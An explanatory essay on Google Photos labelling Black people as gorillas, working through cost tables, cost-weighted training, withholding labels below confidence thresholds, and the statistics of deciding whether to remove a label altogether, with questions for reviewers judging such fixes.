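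No list of questions will cover everything. Flickr's software labelled concentration camps "jungle gyms", and "concentration camp" probably wasn't one of its categories. If it wasn't, a cost table would have had no row for it, and the company couldn't have asked anyone how bad the mistake was. Costs can also change after people have answered. Russell notes that people's preferences shift, and a harmless word can become a term of abuse within a few years. A company therefore has to keep listening after the launch and treat complaints, such as Alciné's tweet, as answers to questions it failed to ask.

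### Whose answers count

Chan and colleagues list the people who might set the costs for a self-driving car, including engineers, companies, philosophers, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public. They don't choose between them, and they take no position on using the costs from their own survey. For photo labels, the designers know best which mistakes the software is likely to make, and the users have to live with the results. But a survey of all users would mainly collect the views of people who are not at risk of being labelled as gorillas.

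Suppose that ten users say how much worse it is to label a person "gorilla" than to miss a gorilla. Nine say 1, and the tenth, who is Black, says 10,000. There are at least three ways to combine their answers:

| Way of combining the answers | Resulting cost |
|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1 |
| Geometric mean (the average of the powers of ten) | 2.5 |
| Ordinary average | 1,000.9 |

The tenth user's answer has no effect on the median. It has almost no effect on the geometric mean either, though that is a natural choice for a scale that runs from 1 to 1,000,000. The ordinary average gives his answer enough weight to protect him, and it equals the expected cost in the earlier example, where the software assigned a 10% probability to the error costing 10,000. But one prankster who answers 1,000,000 to everything can dominate the average. The choice of formula can therefore matter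 more than what the respondents say.

A better survey would give most weight to the people the mistake would hurt. They know things about it that the other nine users have to imagine, and those nine lose very little if the software is careful with one label. But it would be unpleasant for Black respondents to spend hours ranking racist insults so that an app can sort photos, and no respondent speaks for the whole group. Other people or a language model could at least shorten the task by first drawing up a few candidate labels.

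Respondents also find it hard to say how many times worse one error is than another. In the driving survey, 412 participants rated its difficulty, and the average was 3.04 on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). One participant wrote that school grades or marks from 1 to 10 would have been easier. That is surely true, but a scale from 1 to 10 can't express a ratio of 1,000 unless somebody decides what each mark is worth. Another said they only got a feel for the ratings as the survey went on, which suggests discarding the first few answers or letting people go back and change them.

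Some people will refuse to name a ratio and insist that no number of mislabelled terriers could be as bad as one such insult. Taken literally, this gives the insult an infinite cost, which amounts to removing the label. It may help to ask these people about risk instead. They may still be able to say whether one wrong "gorilla" label among a billion photos would be a reason to switch the label off.

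The answers don't have to be very exact. If missing a gorilla has a cost of 1, one group might put the cost of labelling a person as a gorilla at 1,000 and another at 10,000. Those two costs lead to different labels only for photos with a "person" score between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%.

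## Deciding when to label, withhold a label or remove it

A company that has roughly estimated how much harm each kind of error does can use those estimates when training the classifier, when choosing what to show on a single photo, or when deciding whether to offer a label at all. In 2015, Google went straight to removing the gorilla label. It had good reason to, but a milder option might have let users find some of their photos of gorillas.

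### Building the costs into training

The usual way to put costs into training is to multiply the loss on each photo by a weight that depends on the photo's true category:

weighted loss = average over all training photos of *w*(*t*) × (−ln *p*)

where *t* is the true category and *p* is the score of the correct label.

This changes what the scores mean. Suppose that the network can't tell certain photos apart, that a share *q* of them show people, and that photos of people have *w* times the weight of the others. The score for "person" that gives the lowest loss is no longer *q*. It is

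*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*)

If photos of people get a weight of 99 in training, a photo with a 1% chance of showing a person gets a "person" score of 0.5. Picking the label with the highest weighted score leads to the same choices as using ordinary scores with a cost ratio of 99 to 1. In theory, engineers can therefore apply the costs during training or afterwards, but not both. If they weighted photos of people by 1,000 and then applied a cost of 1,000 to the resulting scores, the software would behave as if the insult had a cost of a million.

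Such a weight is blunter than a cost table, because it does as much to keep "dog" off photos of people as to keep "gorilla" off them. Olmo and colleagues instead put a whole table into the loss, so that for a picture of a truck the network got some credit for a high "car" score and less for a high "frog" score. On the standard test pictures, the network trained with people's ratings did slightly worse than the ordinary one on two computed measures of how reasonable its mistakes were (16 against 18, and 76 against 80), but on a harder collection it did better on both (876 against 780, and 2,674 against 2,505). Such a loss also teaches the network to spread its scores over the more reasonable wrong labels even when a picture is clear, so the scores are no longer probabilities.

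Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested how closely a real network's scores match the formula for inflated scores. They used a well-known network for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays and 112,120 images, about 1.3% of them labelled as pneumonia. They weighted pneumonia images and other images at 0.7 and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.99 and 0.01. They trained the network 400 times with each pair of weights and averaged the scores.

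The scores rose almost exactly as the formula predicts. With the most extreme weights, a score of 0.5 meant a chance of pneumonia of about 1%, which would badly mislead a doctor who read the score as a probability. Anyone who knows the weight can reverse the inflation, and Caplin and colleagues did so to see whether the networks had learned equally well. The networks trained with the mildest weights did best by all three standards, including the one that the most extreme weights were meant to serve. By that standard, their average loss was 0.01365, against 0.01370 for those trained with the most extreme weights. The gap is less than half a percent, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

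The same three economists and David Autor of MIT then compared the two approaches directly. For *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), they trained some networks with weights and others without, and corrected the second kind's scores for the costs afterwards. They judged both by the weighted loss, which should have favoured the networks trained on it:

| Category given extra weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with costs applied afterwards | Improvement |
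|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Infiltration (X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat (small photos, 10 categories) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree (small photos, 100 categories) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Their explanation is that with heavy weights, learning reduces the network's loss by less. At 99 to 1, an image with a 30% chance of pneumonia gets a score of 0.977 and one with a 60% chance gets 0.993. Learning to tell such images apart hardly changes the loss, so training does little to improve the network there.

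The effect on decisions was smaller. Applying the costs after training raised a measure of the decisions' usefulness from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and made no difference for infiltration. But networks trained without weights and never corrected did clearly worse than the weighted ones, so the costs have to be applied at some stage.

### When the weights stop working

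Weights can lose their effect when training is very long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small pictures of each. The weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early on, they strongly affected how many test pictures the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training pictures, there was no clear connection between the weights and that number.

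By then, networks with very different weights also agreed about individual pictures. Agreement averaged 82% across 17 weightings, compared with 78% among networks that had the same weights but different random starting points. The 82% is slightly inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks, which vary less than single networks do.

A small model has to get some training pictures wrong, and the weights determine which ones, but a large network can get them all right. Once every correct label has a score close to 1, the loss on every picture is close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight of 256 still leaves it close to zero. Mathematicians had already proved that certain simple networks end up with the same dividing line between two categories whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) extended the theory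 to deeper networks.

Byrd and Lipton found that the weights kept some of their effect if training stopped early or large numbers inside the network were penalised. They disliked the penalty because it makes a weight's effect depend on a setting unrelated to how serious each error is. The effect also faded when their tests were repeated in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), and the penalty did not restore it when one category had fewer training pictures than the other. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang (2021) attributes the problem to cross-entropy rather than the size of the network. With a loss that shrinks more slowly as the scores improve, the weights kept working, and test accuracy was up to 9% better than with weighted cross-entropy.

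Weights can still help when a group is scarce in the training data. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 of training, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. If Google had too few photos of Black people, as its former employees said, extra weight on those photos might have helped in the same way, provided the engineers stopped training early enough.

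They could also have retrained only the network's last layer, which has far fewer numbers to adjust. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that weights do work there, but the usual ones are too small. Suppose one category makes up 20% of the photos and the layer has one adjustable number for every five photos. The usual weight for the rarer category is 4, because the other is four times as common. In the paper's simplified model, equal error rates for the two categories require a weight of 7. With more than two adjustable numbers for every five photos, no weight is enough. These weights correct for a shortage of data and don't account for how insulting an error is.

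For the insulting label, the evidence favours training without cost weights and then applying the costs to the scores. But a network trained until it fits every photo often gives scores too near 0 or 1, which makes applying the costs afterwards unreliable too. The X-ray networks' scores were good partly because the researchers stopped training early and averaged many networks.

### Withholding a label from one photo

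The discussion so far has assumed that the software must label every photo. In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, the engineer C. K. Chow set out the standard rule for withholding a label. Withholding a label also does some harm, and the software should do it whenever that harm is less than the expected harm of the best label.

If every wrong label costs 1 and a blank costs 0.1, the software shows its best label only when the score is above 0.9. With unequal costs, the required score depends on the label. Let a blank cost 0.1, labelling a person "gorilla" cost 1,000, and labelling a gorilla "person" cost 1. "Gorilla" then has a lower expected cost than a blank only if

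*p*(person) × 1,000 < 0.1

so the score for "person" must be below 0.0001. "Person" needs only a score above 0.9:

| Score for "person" | Expected cost of "gorilla" | Expected cost of "person" | Cost of a blank | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 950 | 0.05 | 0.1 | "Person" |
| 0.45 | 450 | 0.55 | 0.1 | Blank |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.1 | Blank |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 0.1 | Blank |
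| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.1 | "Gorilla" |

The photo with a "person" score of 0.005 almost certainly shows a gorilla. Without the option of a blank, these costs made the software call it a person, which is a safe answer but a silly one. The photo that scored 0.0005 went into the "gorillas" album even with the cost table in place, and now gets no label. (If it shows a Black man, as in the earlier example, the rule has saved him from the insult without the classifier ever having recognised him.)

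But the rule can't help if a photo shows a person and the score for "person" is one in a million. The expected cost of showing the label "gorilla" would then appear to be 0.001, and the software would show it. A company that relies on scores below 0.0001 needs to know that they match how often the photos actually show people, in Black users' libraries as well as white users', and it would have to check tens of thousands of photos to find out.

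Perhaps few photos justify such scores. If users have one photo of a gorilla for every 10,000 photos of people, the software starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against a gorilla and has to reach 10,000 to 1 in favour. The evidence in the photo must therefore shift the odds by a factor of about 100 million. A sharp close-up might provide that much evidence, but a dark shape behind the glass at a zoo probably wouldn't.

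Withholding labels can also be unfair. If photos of Black people tend to get lower "person" scores, more of them will fall below 0.9 and get no label, and the photos' owners will find fewer of them when they search. A missing label is much better than a slur, but users are unlikely to publicize it, so the company has to count missing labels by group itself.

Google Lens has shown similar pictures in place of a label. When The New York Times tried it in 2023, it suggested the likely breed of a dog but did not name a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon or an orangutan. It showed pictures that looked similar, and for the gorilla these were other gorillas. This gives a user who wants to identify an animal most of an answer. But showing pictures of gorillas in response to a photo of a Black person would be almost as insulting as using the word, so leaving out the name is not enough to make a doubtful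 match safe.

### Removing a label from every photo

Withholding depends on the score of each photo. If the company can't trust the scores, it can look at the label as a whole. Let *v* be the value to users of each correct "gorilla" label, *H* the harm of each wrong one, and *e* the share of the labels shown that are wrong. Keeping the label pays only if

(1 − *e*) × *v* > *e* × *H*

or, rearranged, if *e* is less than *v*/(*v* + *H*). With *v* = 1 and *H* = 1,000,000, the break-even point is about one wrong label in a million.

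In the example of leaving the label blank, a missing label counted as 0.1 units of harm and the insult as 1,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. A ratio of a million to 1 is a hundred times stricter, and would suit someone who counts the harm to everyone who hears of the insult as well as to the person in the photo.

The company also has to show that its error share is below the break-even point. As with testing Cloud Vision, if it checks *n* labels and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one in a million, it has to check about 3 million labels without finding an error. If it finds one, it has to check about 4.7 million in total.

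| Harm of a wrong label, compared with the value of a correct one | Break-even share of wrong labels | Error-free labels needed | Photos of people that the classifier may call "gorilla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000,000 times | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The last column again assumes one photo of a gorilla for every 10,000 photos of people. It is much stricter than the second column because the classifier has so many more chances to mislabel a person.

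It also makes more sense to remove "gorilla" than "dog" because photos of gorillas are rarer. A classifier might label one in every million photos of people "gorilla" and another one in every million "dog". If there is one photo of a dog for every ten of people, about one "dog" label in 100,000 is wrong. With one photo of a gorilla for every 10,000 of people, about one "gorilla" label in 100 is wrong. If mislabelling a person is 10,000 times as bad as leaving out a correct label, the company should keep "dog" and remove "gorilla", even though the classifier is equally unlikely to apply either word to a person.

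A company of Google's size could feasibly check 3 million labels. At two seconds each, one person would need about 208 working days, and 20 people could finish in a fortnight. It would be harder to get enough users to agree to let strangers look at their photos. The labels should also come from as many libraries as possible, because the rule of three assumes that errors are independent. The labels on 80 photos from one concert can all be wrong for the same reason, so 3 million labels from a few thousand zoo visitors would be much weaker evidence than 3 million independent ones.

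### Was Google right to remove it?

Google said in 2023 that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm", which is the inequality above in words. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, joined the company after the incident and worked with the Photos team. She had left Google by the time she spoke to The New York Times, but she still defended the removal, "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating stereotypes.

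In July 2015 this was surely correct. Google's software had just filled an album with wrong labels, and a first attempt at a fix had failed. Google had no grounds for claiming an error share below one in 1,000, let alone one in a million. The label's benefit was also small, since most people have few photos of gorillas and can look for photos from their day at the zoo instead. Some people do want such labels, though. In 2019 an iPhone user complained on Apple's support forum that the software "can't find monkeys in photos on my device", and a primatologist would presumably have more use for them.

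Mitchell also pointed out that billions of people use Google's services, so even a fault that affects one user in a billion will come to light. She called such a mistake "the poisoned needle in a haystack" and said that one is enough to have massive social ramifications.

Scale doesn't affect the inequality if every wrong label does the same harm, because a service with 1,000 times as many users has 1,000 times as many correct labels as well as wrong ones. Scale does matter if most of the harm comes from the first error that becomes public. If one "gorilla" label in a million is wrong, an app that shows 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of at least one error, while an app that shows 10 million is practically certain to have one.

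Yet the large app also does 1,000 times as much good, while its risk of a scandal is only 100 times as high. It would therefore have the better case for keeping the label if a scandal did the same harm at either company. But a scandal is clearly worse when the company is famous, and the insult reaches more people. Mitchell's argument is therefore a good reason to set *H* very high at Google and not to treat a tiny error rate as zero, but it doesn't show that a large company should never restore a label.

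Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, was more concerned with what the removal left unsolved, asking, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" He suspected that Google and Apple could already tell primates from people, and were keeping the feature off because another mistake would damage their reputations. In 2018, when he was at the University of Virginia studying ways to constrain vision systems in self-driving cars, he had told Wired that it is hard to anticipate everything a system will see once it is in use.

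His question is more pressing for self-driving cars. A photo app can leave a picture unlabelled without hurting anyone, but a car has to brake or drive on even when its software can't tell whether there is a person ahead. Its makers can't solve that problem by deleting a label. If the underlying weakness is in how the software recognises dark-skinned people, removing "gorilla" from Google Photos doesn't help a car detect a dark-skinned pedestrian.

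Alciné was dismayed to learn in 2023 that the problem was still not fully solved. He told The New York Times that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." and that people rely on technology too readily. Removing the label arguably protected him, since the app could no longer apply it to his friends. But he had heard Google promise longer-term fixes, and eight years later he could see only that the label was missing. His distrust is reasonable even if the classifier has improved enormously, because Google has given him no way to judge its progress.

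Mitchell's defence and Ordóñez's objection are compatible, because she was deciding whether to show a label and he wanted to know whether the classifier worked. Her "at least for a while" is harder to reconcile with eight years, in which Google had ample time to check a few million labels. As far as is known, Google has never said whether it did so.

### What the removal left undone

Removing a label treats some errors as worse than others. Google in effect treated a wrong "gorilla" label as so harmful that no score could justify using the word, while it kept labels such as "horse" and "hubcap". It made this change by hand, for one word at first, after the harm had happened. The decision didn't require a survey or a new kind of network, and Google could have made it before the launch.

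Removing the label "gorilla" struck out one column of the cost table, the one for photos given that label. That column includes all the correct uses of the label, as well as harmless errors such as a bear or a black sofa labelled "gorilla". The insulting errors are in the row for photos of people. The table has about 1,100 labels, so striking out four columns leaves nearly all of that row as it was. Since then, Apple's or Google's software has applied "animal", "mammal" and "dog" to pictures of Black people or characters. A company can't remove "dog" from a photo app without making the app much less useful. The company could withhold the word from any photo that might show a person, but removing labels does nothing to prepare it to do that.

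Removing a label does not improve the model's scores either. The software might show its next-best guess instead, and any feature that relied on recognising a Black man as a person would work as poorly as before. Google had blocked "gorilla" for more than two years when Wired searched for Black people and got antelope and black-and-white photographs. Those searches may have failed for other reasons, including a decision by Google not to sort people by race, but blocking an animal name could not have improved them.

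Removing the label also meant that Google lost the complaints that would have shown whether the error persisted. The company told Wired that users could report mistakes in the app, but users can't report a label they never see. According to The New York Times, Google worked on the technology behind the scenes but "never allowed users to judge those efforts". The newspaper described this as common practice in the industry and compared it to Microsoft's decision to limit conversations with its Bing chatbot after some had gone badly wrong.

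### What to ask before accepting a removal as a repair

A reviewer, a regulator or a journalist who hears that a company has fixed an offensive label by removing it could reasonably ask:

1. What share of the labels was wrong before the removal, and what would it be now if the label were switched back on? The company should say how many labels it checked, how many libraries they came from, and how many of those belonged to the people the error insults.
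2. How much worse than a missing label did it take the error to be, and whose harm did it count? If the answer is mainly the company's own embarrassment, it will have been slower to act on insults that are unlikely to reach the news.
3. Did it try withholding the label from doubtful photos first? If it did and the insult still got through, the scores are overconfident, and other labels probably have the same fault.
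4. Has anyone read through the rest of the row for photos of people? This takes an afternoon, so there is little excuse for a no.
5. Do the company's other products use the same classifier? In 2018 Google had removed the label from Google Photos while its service for businesses still used it.
6. Do photos of Black people now get "person" scores as high as other people's, and as few blanks?
7. What result would persuade the company to restore the label, and who outside it will see the test? "At least for a while" needs an end date, or at least an error rate.

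The sixth question matters most. A company that can answer it well may have sound reasons to keep the label disabled indefinitely. Without a good answer, the company has stopped the insulting label from appearing but still has the classifier that produced it.
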